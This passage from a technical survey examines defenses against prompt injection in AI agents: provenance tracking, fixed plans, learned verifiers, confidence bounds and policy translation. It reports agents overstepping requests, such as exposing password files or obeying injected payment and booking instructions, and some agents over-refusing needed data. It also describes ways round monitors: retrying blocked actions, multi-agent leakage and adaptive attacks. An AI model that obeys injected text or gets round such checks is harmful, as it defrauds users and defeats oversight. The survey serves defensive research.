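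The AgentDojo results also have limits. The attacks were the benchmark's standard ones, not adapted to FORGE, and at least one rule names a tool from AgentDojo. Palumbo and colleagues also ran the FIDES policy on AgentDojo's built-in agent, without the planner that Costa and colleagues designed for that policy. The 33.2% is therefore not a fair measure of FIDES as a whole.

### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

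FIDES reduces over-tainting by keeping untrusted text away from the *planner*, the model that chooses the actions. When a tool returns an untrusted email, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, or ask a *quarantined* LLM, which has no tools, to extract something from it. The answer goes into another variable. The planner's context stays trusted, so its later actions are trusted too.

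If the planner's next step depends on the email's content, the planner can query the quarantined model for a yes or no. An injected instruction can change that answer, but the answer carries only one bit, and a policy may allow that risk.

Each piece of data carries an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people allowed to read it. Anything derived from several sources is untrusted if any source is, and only people allowed to read every source may read the result. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an agent working for Alex reads one email from Priya and another from Marco. The permitted readers of a reply based on both are

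{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the agent may not send it to Marco without asking. This prevents Priya's sales figures from reaching him, although nobody is attacking.

Costa and colleagues enforce two main rules. A consequential call may go ahead only if it comes from trusted data, and data may go only to people allowed to read it. They prove that their tracking can enforce *explicit secrecy*. Let g be the combined effect of the agent's steps on the stored data. If two starting states d₁ and d₂ agree on all public data, written d₁ =_L d₂, then

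g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

Secret data therefore cannot flow directly into public data. But the property holds the sequence of steps fixed, so it does not cover what an observer learns from which steps the agent chooses, such as asking for more time to pay. Noninterference would also cover this, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive in practice.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, after removing misjudged cases. No attacks succeeded when FIDES's policies were enforced. But they had labelled a data field as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it, so the result shows that enforcement works when the labels are right. In a new setting, someone has to choose the labels without a list of the attacks.

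Averaged over AgentDojo's four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without policies and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. With o1, an early reasoning model that handled the variables better, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under the same policies grew to 16 points. Other failures are inherent in the policy. Some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy prevents when the file is untrusted.

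Microsoft (2026) has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature, and GitHub's command-line coding agent also has experimental support for it. When a call fails a check, these systems can prompt the user instead of blocking the call, and the dialog can show where the untrusted data came from.

### Fixing the plan in advance

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also separates a planner from a quarantined model, but the planner commits to its actions earlier. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the planner sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and labels each value with its origin. Before each tool call, it also checks the developer's policies on these labels. For the invoice agent, a simplified program might be:

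```
email = read_inbox()
invoice = extract("payee account and amount due", email)
send_money(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

Here `extract` calls the quarantined model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting guarantee *control-flow integrity*, meaning that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan determined only by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can influence which branch of the plan the program takes, but it can't add a new one. An instruction in an email to forward the whole inbox has no effect, because the program contains no call that forwards anything.

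An attacker can redirect the payment without adding a new call, just by getting `extract` to return the wrong account. The program then pays that account as planned. To prevent this, a developer has to add a policy on the account number, such as the rule about known accounts.

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues show that it can fail when agents delegate work to each other, even if each uses CaMeL. In their demonstration, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A second agent fetches the data, which contains an injected instruction to email everything to an outsider. Neither agent changes its plan. But the coordinator puts the summary into its request to a third agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent's planner reads the injected instruction and adds the email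 to its program.

Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The benchmark's attacks rarely exploited the gap between agents, so the 0.2% is a poor estimate of how often an attacker who knows about the gap would succeed.

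Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the drop in completed AgentDojo tasks under CaMeL as comparatively modest, and find that the drop under multi-CaMeL tends to shrink as models improve. In *ToolFence*'s tests, CaMeL was also significantly slower than defenses that only changed the prompt or filtered the input. A fixed plan suits some jobs better than others. Costa and colleagues classify only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks as ones where the right sequence of calls depends on what the tools return, compared with 44% of its banking tasks.

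### The case for deterministic boundaries

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that no amount of training can secure what an agent is authorized to do. The model receives everything as a single stream of text, and the markers that show where each part begins are also text, so an attacker can imitate them. A model trained to tell instructions from data has to judge by content, which the attacker controls.

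Researchers compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Filters for suspicious words never fully solved that problem. The reliable solution was to send commands and data to the database separately, so that nothing typed into the form could run as a command. By analogy, a program outside the model should determine an agent's permissions by checking labels that no email can alter.

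Bhattarai and Vu state as a theorem that if a system separates instructions from data only by learned judgements about content, some input will, with non-zero probability, make it treat untrusted text as an instruction. Their proof is only a sketch and largely asserts that an attacker can cross any learned boundary. The theorem is also weak for a model that samples its output, since a one-in-a-billion chance of failure would satisfy it. It therefore doesn't show that learned defenses are too unreliable to use, and Bhattarai and Vu accept that such defenses can reduce the number of successful attacks.

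A measured rate is evidence only about the attacks in the test, whereas a monitor that refuses every payment to an unlisted account does so however persuasive an email requesting one is. When a fixed rule can identify an action that nobody should ever take, there is little reason to rely on a model's judgement to prevent it.

But Bhattarai and Vu limit their claim to *authorization security*, which means preventing actions that the deployment's policy forbids. They acknowledge that an agent can still do harm through permitted actions. For example, in three attacked runs in FORGE's evaluation, the agent obeyed an injected instruction to book the most expensive hotel in Paris. The booking matched the city and dates the user had requested, and the hotel was in a trusted catalogue. The user had also set a price limit, but no rule checked it.

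### The annual contract as a test

The annual contract is harder to stop because it involves no attacker. The table applies three of the mechanisms to each version of the story. It assumes that the operator's records include the account ending in 4417, that CaMeL has no policy on account numbers, and that CaMeL's quarantined model treats the forged email as genuine.

| Mechanism | Honest invoice | Redirected payment | New supplier | Annual contract |
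|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted and secret data in the context | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| FORGE's rules on arguments | Passes | Blocks | Blocks | Passes |
| CaMeL's fixed plan | Passes | Passes | Passes | Prevents |
| What the user wants | Pay | Block | Pay | Block |

FORGE's rules on arguments give the same verdicts as the simple rule about known accounts. They check that the account came from a trusted record and that the user requested a payment. Both are true for the annual fee, so better provenance tracking would not change the result. The user authorized one payment for a particular purpose, and whether the second payment serves that purpose does not depend on where the account number came from.

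CaMeL prevents the second payment because the program contains only one call to `send_money`. Adding a rule about known accounts would also stop the redirected payment, leaving a mistake only in the case of the new supplier. But the supplier could put the annual fee on the same bill as the monthly charge. The quarantined model would then return the total as the amount due, and the program would pay both with its single call.

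The number of payments in the plan is also a learned judgement, made by the language model that serves as CaMeL's planner. It wrote one call because it interpreted "pay this month's invoice" as one payment. If the user had written "deal with the supplier's email", the planner might have written a loop that pays every amount the email mentions. The interpreter would enforce that plan just as strictly, and the annual fee would be paid without violating control-flow integrity.

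## Learned verifiers that judge whether an action serves the task

A record of where data came from can't show whether a request to pay one invoice covers a year's fee in advance, because that depends on what the request means. A learned verifier estimates the answer in place of the oracles H_a and H_Tr, and it is sometimes wrong.

### From a score to a decision

A learned verifier that checks actions before they happen typically receives the user's request, some or all of the trace, and the proposed tool call. It returns a verdict or a score, often with a reason. Suppose the score s runs from 0 (the action clearly serves the request) to 1 (it clearly does not). The harness blocks the call if s ≥ τ, where τ is a chosen *threshold*. Lowering τ catches more violations but also raises more false alarms. A harness can also use two thresholds and ask the user about any call whose score is between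 them.

The table uses invented scores to show how this might work for the invoice agent. It includes the case where the supplier really has changed banks and sends an email identical to the attacker's.

| Case | Score | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.4 | τ = 0.2 | What the user wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest invoice | 0.05 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Pay |
| New supplier | 0.30 | Passes | Passes | Blocks | Pay |
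| Redirected payment | 0.45 | Passes | Blocks | Blocks | Block |
| Genuine change of bank | 0.45 | Passes | Blocks | Blocks | Pay |
| Annual contract | 0.80 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Block |

With a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5, the judge accepts the new supplier and stops the annual fee, neither of which the rule about known accounts could do. It accepts the supplier because the user asked to pay the invoice, the invoice names the account, and a new supplier would have no payment history. It stops the fee because the user asked to pay for one month and the second payment buys a year.

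No threshold gets all five cases right, because the forged email and the genuine one receive the same score. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, prove that a better judge would not help with such a pair. Let p be the probability that the payment goes through, given everything the verifier knows. Since it knows the same things in both cases, p is the same in both, and

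P(pays the attacker) + P(blocks the supplier) = p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of 1/2 or more. The theorem applies only where two such cases look identical, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not claim that every deployment contains such a pair. More information can separate the cases, such as when the user calls the supplier on a number they already had.

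### Task Shield

In *The Task Shield* (December 2024), Jia, Qin and colleagues proposed a three-step defense that checks whether an instruction serves the user's task instead of whether it is harmful.

First, an LLM extracts the instructions from every message. User instructions go into a list of goals, T. The agent's instructions include its planned steps and tool calls, and instructions from tool outputs include any text that the agent might act on. The prompt requires the LLM to extract even implicit or nested instructions, because the shield cannot check any that the LLM misses.

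Second, the LLM scores how much each instruction e contributes to each goal t, from 0 to 1, and the shield adds up the scores:

C(e) = Σ c(e, t), summed over all goals t in T

Useful intermediate steps receive credit. If the user wants to book a meeting room, checking which rooms are free scores high. If the user wants to share the project budget, searching the recent files for it gets a medium score because the search is reasonable but may not find it.

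Third, if C(e) is zero, the shield treats the instruction as misaligned. It blocks a misaligned tool call and sends the agent feedback that identifies the failed instruction, the risk and the user's goals. If the instruction came from a tool's output, the agent still receives the output, but with this feedback attached.

A threshold of zero is lenient. If the LLM scored the annual contract at 0.1 because a discount from the same supplier seemed loosely related to paying its invoice, the contract would pass. Adding up the scores also makes it easier to pass when the user has several goals, because a small contribution to any of them is enough.

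Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The strongest of three attacks succeeded in 47.69% of cases without a defense and 2.07% with the shield. A detector for injections in the tool outputs reduced the rate only to 7.95%. The shield did worst on the banking tasks, where 6.25% of attacks succeeded. The attacks were fixed in advance, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to the shield might defeat the LLM it uses for extraction and scoring.

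### Judging the text or judging the action

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenses should judge whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request. Many defenses instead judge whether the text returned by a tool looks like an injection. An attacker can reword that text until it no longer looks suspicious, but cannot change the request.

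To test this, He and colleagues ran seven defenses against fixed attacks and then against *adaptive* attacks, which use the results of earlier attempts to improve later ones. With Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the most successful fixed attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. The choice of cases may explain some of this increase. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive ones ran on 40 that He and colleagues had picked because the undefended model was vulnerable to them.

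Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian provide cleaner evidence from 4,200 pairs of business emails, which they wrote so that the two emails in each pair differed in a single clause. In one of the two, that clause claimed an authorization the user had not given. They gave the emails, without the user's request, to two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's classifier for detecting injections. The two versions had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless email, so guessing gives 0.5.

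Training on such emails would probably improve these scores but would not solve the problem, because a claim of authorization is harmless when it is true.

He and colleagues also criticize Task Shield, which they describe as a prompt that contains the user's task but never checks whether the next action follows from it. This does not match the paper by Jia and colleagues, in which Task Shield scores each tool call and blocks the misaligned ones. He and colleagues did not test Task Shield.

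### Training an agent to check itself

RETA, He and colleagues' own defense, trains the agent to write a short check after reading a tool's output and before making its next calls. In the check, the agent has to identify anything in the output meant to redirect it and show that its planned calls follow from the user's request and not from instructions in the data. RETA has no separate judge when the agent is in use.

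Training has two stages. In the first, another model generates attacks against an undefended copy of the agent. If this model were rewarded only for success, it would keep repeating the first attack that worked, so it also earns a reward for variety. An LLM rates from 1 to 5 how well the strategies already collected explain a new attack, and the reward for variety is

1 − (rating − 1) / 4

An attack that the collection fully explains earns nothing, and one that it does not explain at all earns 1.

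In the second stage, the agent is trained on the successful attacks with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely. A run earns one reward if the agent does not carry out the attacker's task and another if it completes the user's task. A third, smaller reward depends on an LLM judge's rating of how well the written checks meet the two requirements.

He and colleagues tested RETA against six adaptive attacks on AgentDojo. The average attack success rate fell from 32.1% to 2.92% with Qwen3-4B and from 14.2% to 3.75% with Llama-3.1-8B. With MetaSecAlign, the best existing defense in the comparison and also based on training, the rates were 12.5% and 5.00%.

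The samples are small. Each attack ran on 40 cases per model, so 2.92% is 7 successes in 240 attempts. The most effective attack on Qwen3-4B succeeded in 3 of 40 cases, with a 95% confidence interval that extends to about 20%. Both models are also much smaller than those behind leading commercial agents.

The written check seems to help. In a simpler form of training, without reinforcement learning, adding the check reduced the success rate of one adaptive attack from 40.0% to 27.5%, and that of fixed attacks the agent had not seen in training from 19.6% to 4.19%.

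But the check does not determine what the agent does. In some failures, the agent wrote that an instruction was untrusted and still carried it out. Training rewards security and task completion based on the whole run, so it does not directly reward the agent for acting on its check.

In other failures, the agent refused to use data that it needed. The second requirement, that calls be derivable from the request alone, may encourage this. The new supplier's account number appears only in an email, so on a strict reading the agent should not pay the invoice.

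### Inspecting what the agent changed

A judge that has only the trace may miss harm that the trace does not show. *SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) examines the computer after the run as well as the trace. It is designed for computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing.

SCOUT first uses a model without tools to decide what to check. The model receives the request, a screenshot from before the run and the agent's actions, but not the agent's reasoning, which might contain false claims about what the agent did. It lists the results the user asked for and up to eight actions that might be unsafe. A second step checks these points by running commands, operating the desktop and retrieving screenshots from the run. It returns one verdict on whether the agent completed the task and another on whether it acted safely.

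In one test, the user asked the agent to change the permissions of all files in a folder "and any related parent directories". The agent changed the permissions of every file in the user's home directory. The screenshots did not show which files this affected, but SCOUT inspected the disk and found that every user of the computer could now read files storing passwords and keys. It judged the task complete but the run unsafe.

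Chen and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision, P, is the share of flagged runs that really are unsafe, and recall, R, is the share of unsafe runs that the verifier flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The completion score is calculated the same way for runs judged successful. The table compares SCOUT with two of the other verifiers, all using GPT-5.6 Terra. The F1 scores are for AutoElicit-Bench, and the last column shows how often the verdicts matched the safety labels of a second benchmark, OS-Blind.

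| Verifier | Inspects the computer | Completion F1 | Unsafe F1 | OS-Blind accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI | No | 56.7 | 69.1 | 70.0% |
| VAGEN | Yes | 68.7 | 29.4 | 39.2% |
| SCOUT | Yes | 74.5 | 75.4 | 76.4% |

VAGEN could inspect the computer but was worse at detecting unsafe runs than ZeroGUI, which received only screenshots and the list of actions. VAGEN originally checked task completion, and Chen and colleagues adapted it for safety. They argue that such verifiers can investigate but can't identify what to look for. When they had SCOUT write its list of what to look for and investigate in a single prompt, its unsafe F1 score fell from 75.4 to 53.1. The model also used an average of only 204 tokens (short pieces of text) to reason about the list, down from 1,642.

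An F1 score alone does not determine the miss rate. SCOUT would score 75.4 if it caught every unsafe run but about 40% of its alarms were false, or if it raised no false alarms but missed about 40% of the unsafe runs. The score also depends on the judging model. It was 69.2 with Kimi K2.5 and 54.5 with the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

SCOUT was weaker at detecting sabotage of the system, because it tends to rely on visible outcomes and does not look closely enough at what the agent was trying to do.

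Although SCOUT works after the run, its verdict can prevent harm if the run can be undone. Chen and colleagues reset the computer after each run that SCOUT judged unsafe and let the agent retry up to twice with SCOUT's feedback. The share of unsafe final runs fell from 30.2% to 17.2%. The invoice agent could use this method on a simulated bank but not a real one.

### Error rates of a deployed classifier

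Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier decides whether to allow actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. Fixed rules allow some low-risk actions, such as reading files, without running the classifier.

The classifier has two stages. A fast filter, which leans towards blocking, gives a yes-or-no answer. If it flags an action, the model considers the same information again, this time reasoning step by step, and blocks the action only if it still finds it unacceptable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives these error rates:

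| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Violation missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Violation missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage has the same effect as a higher threshold. It removes most of the false alarms but lets through more violations.

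The 0.4% false alarm rate is per action, so the rate per run is higher. If errors are independent, a run with 200 harmless calls has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to task alignment because it comes from agents that overstepped. It is also the least certain because it is based on only 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 30%.

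Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one approval request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports that when the safety organization Apollo Research attacked auto mode's classifier, the classifier missed 12% of the attacks before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterward.

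The comparison with people supports using a learned verifier when the alternative is a user clicking "approve" without reading. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Why judges fail

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. A judge could misread an ambiguous request like "deal with the supplier's email", just as CaMeL's planner could, and approve the annual contract.

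Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested a similar situation with 100 email threads. Each contained one request the user had authorized and one they had not, such as confirming a commitment to a vendor. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorized request in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that they had to approve messages to outsiders, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. These models were acting as agents, but a judge must also distinguish authorized requests from unauthorized ones.

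**Attacker-written input.** Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool outputs or the agent's explanations. A malicious email therefore cannot influence it directly, and the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. But a judge with this design would help little against the redirected payment. It would receive a request to pay an invoice and a call that sends 1,200 euros to an account, but could not tell whether the account number came from the real invoice. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier loses this kind of information.

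A judge that reads the inbox could compare the two emails, but it would also be exposed to the attacker's text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested attacks on an email agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that fixed attacks succeeded in 0.67% of cases and adaptive attacks in 96.7%. The attacks targeted the agent rather than a separate judge, but a judge that reads the same text with a similar model may be open to the same manipulation.

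**Inconsistency.** A judge that samples its output can give different verdicts on the same action. This matters if a blocked agent may try again. In auto mode, the agent can keep trying until the classifier has blocked it three times in a row or 20 times in total. Suppose a judge wrongly allows a certain action 20% of the time, and each verdict is independent. An agent that proposes the action up to three times will get it through with probability

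1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

A deterministic judge would give the same verdict on identical input, but a small change in the wording of a call could still change the verdict.

**Shared errors.** Task Shield used the same model as agent and judge, and so did Chen and colleagues when they tested retries with SCOUT's feedback. If the agent misreads "pay this month's invoice" as covering the annual offer, a judge based on the same model may misread it the same way, even if the agent's reasoning is hidden from it.

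Suppose an agent commits a violation in 5% of runs and a judge misses 10% of violations in a general test set. If the errors are independent, violations go undetected in 0.5% of runs. But if the judge misses 80% of this particular agent's violations, they go undetected in 4% of runs. A developer therefore needs to measure the miss rate on violations by the agent that the judge will supervise. A judge based on a different model may share fewer of the agent's errors, but different models can learn the same misconceptions from similar training data.

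### What a clean test record guarantees

Although nobody can prove that a learned verifier is sound, a test can put a statistical limit on its miss rate. Suppose a developer gives the judge 300 independent violations and it catches all of them. If its true miss rate is m, the probability of this result is (1 − m)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of m for which this probability is 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

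A verifier with a true miss rate above 1% would catch all 300 violations in a test less than 5% of the time. If a verifier misses none of n violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 violations without a miss. A single miss among 300 raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

This calculation assumes that the test cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the violations the judge will face in use. It also assumes that the test labels are correct and that the judge doesn't change. A new version of the agent may make different kinds of mistakes, in which case the old bound no longer applies.

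Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4%. But Trajectory Labs repeated each of 72 scenarios 10 times, and counting each scenario only once raises the bound to 4.1%. The test also provides little evidence about the classifier itself, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time, on average, even without auto mode.

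The bound also fails if an attacker chooses the cases. A miss rate is an average over a distribution, so a judge with a 1% miss rate could still miss one particular kind of email every time. A random sample would rarely include that kind of email, but an attacker who finds it can send it to everyone. Even if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

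Adding more test cases from the same distribution does not solve this problem. Testing with adaptive attacks is more informative, but the results apply only to the attackers who took part and the effort they made. In Trajectory Labs' test, for example, the attacks had been optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the models tested. An attacker who could practise on the deployed system might do better.

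### Choosing a threshold with conformal methods

The test of 300 violations evaluates a threshold that the developer has already chosen. *Conformal* methods instead use test cases to choose a threshold that achieves a target miss rate α. The developer collects n violations, has the judge score them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is then the k-th lowest score, where

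k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. (If k is zero, there are too few violations for the chosen target.) The harness again blocks any action that scores τ or more. For a target of 1% and 299 violations, k is 3, so the threshold is the third-lowest score.

The guarantee is that P(s < τ) ≤ α for the score s of a new violation. It relies on *exchangeability*, which means that the new violation is equally likely to occupy any position in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. The judge misses it only if its score is among the k lowest, which has probability at most k/(n + 1). The method works with any judge, even one whose scores are not accurate probabilities. However, the guarantee is an average over all the test sets the developer might have drawn, so the miss rate for one particular threshold can be above α.

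Conformal methods limit misses by lowering the threshold as far as necessary, however many false alarms result, so they do not improve a poor judge. In the invented example at the start of this section, the redirected payment scored 0.45. If such payments make up more than 1% of violations, a target miss rate of 1% will usually require a threshold of 0.45 or lower. The harness will then also block every genuine change of bank. A developer can instead set the threshold using harmless actions, which limits the false alarm rate but not the miss rate.

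An attacker also breaks this guarantee, because a deliberately chosen email is not exchangeable with the test cases. Some conformal methods can correct for a change in the distribution if the developer knows how it has changed, but an attacker will not reveal this. Others adjust the threshold as the developer discovers errors, which keeps the long-run error rate near the target. With the invoice agent, the developer may discover an error only when the real supplier reports a missed payment.

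## Translating requests into rules and text into facts

A solver can check whether a payment satisfies a formula, but it cannot interpret "pay this month's invoice" or an email from the supplier. Another component has to translate the request into a formula and the email into values that the formula can use. In recent systems this component is usually a language model, so a formal check of task alignment tends to depend on two learned steps. An error in either step can make the verdict wrong even when the proof is valid.

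### Rules that parse but mean something else

A translation is *syntactically valid* if a program can parse it. It is *semantically correct* if it permits exactly the traces that whoever wrote the original sentence meant to permit. A parser can check syntactic validity automatically, but there is no comparable automatic test for semantic correctness.

Suppose a company requires approval before every payment, and a model translates this as G(pay → F approve). The formula is valid temporal logic, but it lets the approval come after the payment. The intended rule is G(pay → ONCE approve). A monitor would enforce the wrong formula without reporting an error.

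The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes a starting state and a goal, from which a planner computes a sequence of actions. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations into PDDL were semantically correct. They say such translators produce mostly valid syntax, and they attribute what they call the false-assurance problem to this gap between valid syntax and correct meaning.

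The range is a poor guide to current agents because it comes from a single benchmark and predates models such as GPT-6 Astra. Describing a planning problem also differs from writing a security rule, which may be one line long.

### Turning the invoice request into a rule

A request to pay this month's invoice from the supplier leaves open at least five choices that a translator has to make.

| Choice | One reading | Another reading | A case where they differ |
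|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | The account on the invoice | An account the user has paid before | The new supplier |
| Amount | Exactly the invoice total | The total plus bank charges | A three-euro fee for an instant transfer |
| Date | Issued this month | Due this month | Issued on the 30th, due four weeks later |
| New payees | The agent may add them | The user approves each one | The supplier changes banks |
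| Number | One payment | Every open invoice | The supplier has sent two bills |

Two readings of each already give 32 different rules, and all of them would parse. One reasonable version permits a transfer of amount m to account p only if

∃i [issuer(i) = supplier ∧ account(i) = p ∧ total(i) = m ∧ due(i) ∈ this month ∧ ¬paid(i) ∧ (known(p) ∨ approved(p))]

In words, there must be an unpaid invoice from this supplier, due this month, with the same account and total, and the user must have paid that account before or approved it.

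This rule sends the new supplier to the user for approval, which is better than blocking it. But whether it allows payment for the annual contract depends on what counts as an invoice. If the program that reads the email records the offer as an invoice for the annual fee, the rule allows the payment, because the account is known and the amount matches. Whether the rule enforces what the user authorized therefore depends on how that program sets the variable i.

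### Generating a policy and proving it correct

VeriGuard (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a system from Google researchers, turns a written security policy into a program that checks an agent's actions. It starts from a policy, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and a description of the agent. An LLM writes a Python function that allows or denies an action. In a separate step, an LLM writes constraints on what must be true before the function runs and what must be true of its answer. The system then refines the function and the constraints in three stages.

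1. **Validation.** An LLM lists ambiguities and hidden assumptions, and the user resolves them. If no user is available, the system picks the most plausible reading itself.
2. **Testing.** An LLM writes test cases, and the system revises the function until it passes them or reaches a limit on attempts.
3. **Verification.** Nagini, a program verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function meets its constraints. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the LLM for another revision.

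Nagini's task has the form of a *Hoare triple*:

{C_pre} p {C_post}

The proof shows that if the precondition C_pre is true when the function p starts, p finishes and the postcondition C_post is true at the end. It covers every input that meets the precondition, including inputs no tester thought of, so it is much stronger than a set of passed tests.

But a language model derives both the code and the constraints from the same policy, so both can contain the same mistake. If both treat any address containing `company.com` as a company address, then `eve@company.com.attacker.net` satisfies the constraint and the proof succeeds. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the verification's soundness depends on the user checking by hand that the constraints express what the user meant.

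While the agent is running, another model, an LLM, extracts the function's arguments, such as a list of recipients, from the agent's inputs and outputs. One example in the system's prompts includes a request to email "Dona Jhonson" without giving her address, yet the expected output contains `dona@example.com`. If an extractor guesses an address like this, the verified function will make a correct decision about the guessed address.

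Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, which includes prompt injection and poisoned memory. No attack succeeded with any of four agent models, but none succeeded against a simpler defense either, in which an LLM received the same information and judged compliance directly, without code or proof. Agents completed more tasks with VeriGuard than with the simpler defense, for example 63.3% against 40.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Miculicich and colleagues attribute this to VeriGuard stopping only the malicious part of an action.

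When VeriGuard's components were added one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before the formal verification step, so this benchmark cannot show how much security the proof adds.

Verified policies misclassified some cases on a second benchmark, Mind2Web-SC, which tests rules that forbid certain users from taking certain actions on the web. VeriGuard classified 95.1% to 97.2% of cases correctly, depending on the model, and with two of the three models it missed 1% of the forbidden actions. Either the rules were wrong or the extractor supplied wrong arguments, and the proof doesn't rule out either error. With GPT-4o, VeriGuard's accuracy of 95.1% was below the 98.4% of AGrail, a defense that uses an LLM for the checking.

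### A translation that agreed with every recorded decision

The monitor FORGE has an optional translator that turns policies written in ordinary language into Datalog rules. Palumbo and colleagues put each translation through four checks.

- **Traceability.** The translator splits the policy into numbered requirements, and each rule has to cite one. A requirement without a rule, or a rule without a requirement, counts as an error.
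- **Back-translation.** A model receives a rule without the original text and describes it in plain language. The pipeline compares this description with the requirement.
- **Assumptions about data.** A rule that looks for a field or message role that never occurs will never match, and it produces no error message. The pipeline therefore checks such assumptions against recorded runs.
- **Agreement with a judge.** An LLM reads the written policy and labels every decision in the recorded runs. The translator revises the rules until they agree with the labels, except where someone decides that a label is wrong.

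Palumbo and colleagues translated τ²-bench's airline policy five times, using recorded runs from ten tasks. They then enforced each version on three other tasks, with five trials per task. With their hand-written policy, the agent completed all 15 trials. With the translations, it completed between 10 and 15 trials per version, an average of 89%, although every translation had agreed with the judge on every recorded decision.

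Seven of the eight failures were blocked cancellations on a single task. The airline lets a customer cancel if the ticket is in business class (B), if the booking is less than a day old (D), if the airline has cancelled the flight (A), or if the customer has insurance (I) and a covered reason such as illness (R):

B ∨ D ∨ A ∨ (I ∧ R)

The main fault was to require a covered reason every time, which amounts to

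R ∧ (B ∨ D ∨ A ∨ I)

The recorded runs could not show this because the judge had labelled all three attempted cancellations in them as violations. A rule against all cancellations would have matched those labels just as well.

The translator and the judge also used the same underlying model, so a shared misreading would not have caused a disagreement. The final test was better at detecting rules that are too strict than rules that are too lenient, because a lenient rule causes a visible failure only if the agent attempts the forbidden action in one of the 15 trials.

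These 2026 results and the much worse PDDL figures measure different things. The PDDL study counted translations with the right meaning, while Palumbo and colleagues counted completed tasks. A policy can pass 15 trials and still be wrong about a situation that none of them included.

VeriGuard and FORGE translate standing policies, which is also easier than translating the invoice request. A company can review a standing policy once and apply it to thousands of runs, but each user request needs a new rule. Palumbo and colleagues describe verified synthesis of rules for individual tasks as an open problem.

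### Extracting facts from a trace

*FORMALJUDGE* (February 2026) focuses on turning a trace into facts. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues argue that LLMs are unreliable when they judge a whole run against several requirements at once, but fairly reliable on narrow yes-or-no questions. Their system works in four steps.

1. An LLM breaks the requirements down into *atomic facts*, such as whether a tool returned an error.
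2. The system extracts the facts from the trace. Ordinary code parses structured fields such as prices, and an LLM answers the remaining questions, each with only the relevant part of the trace.
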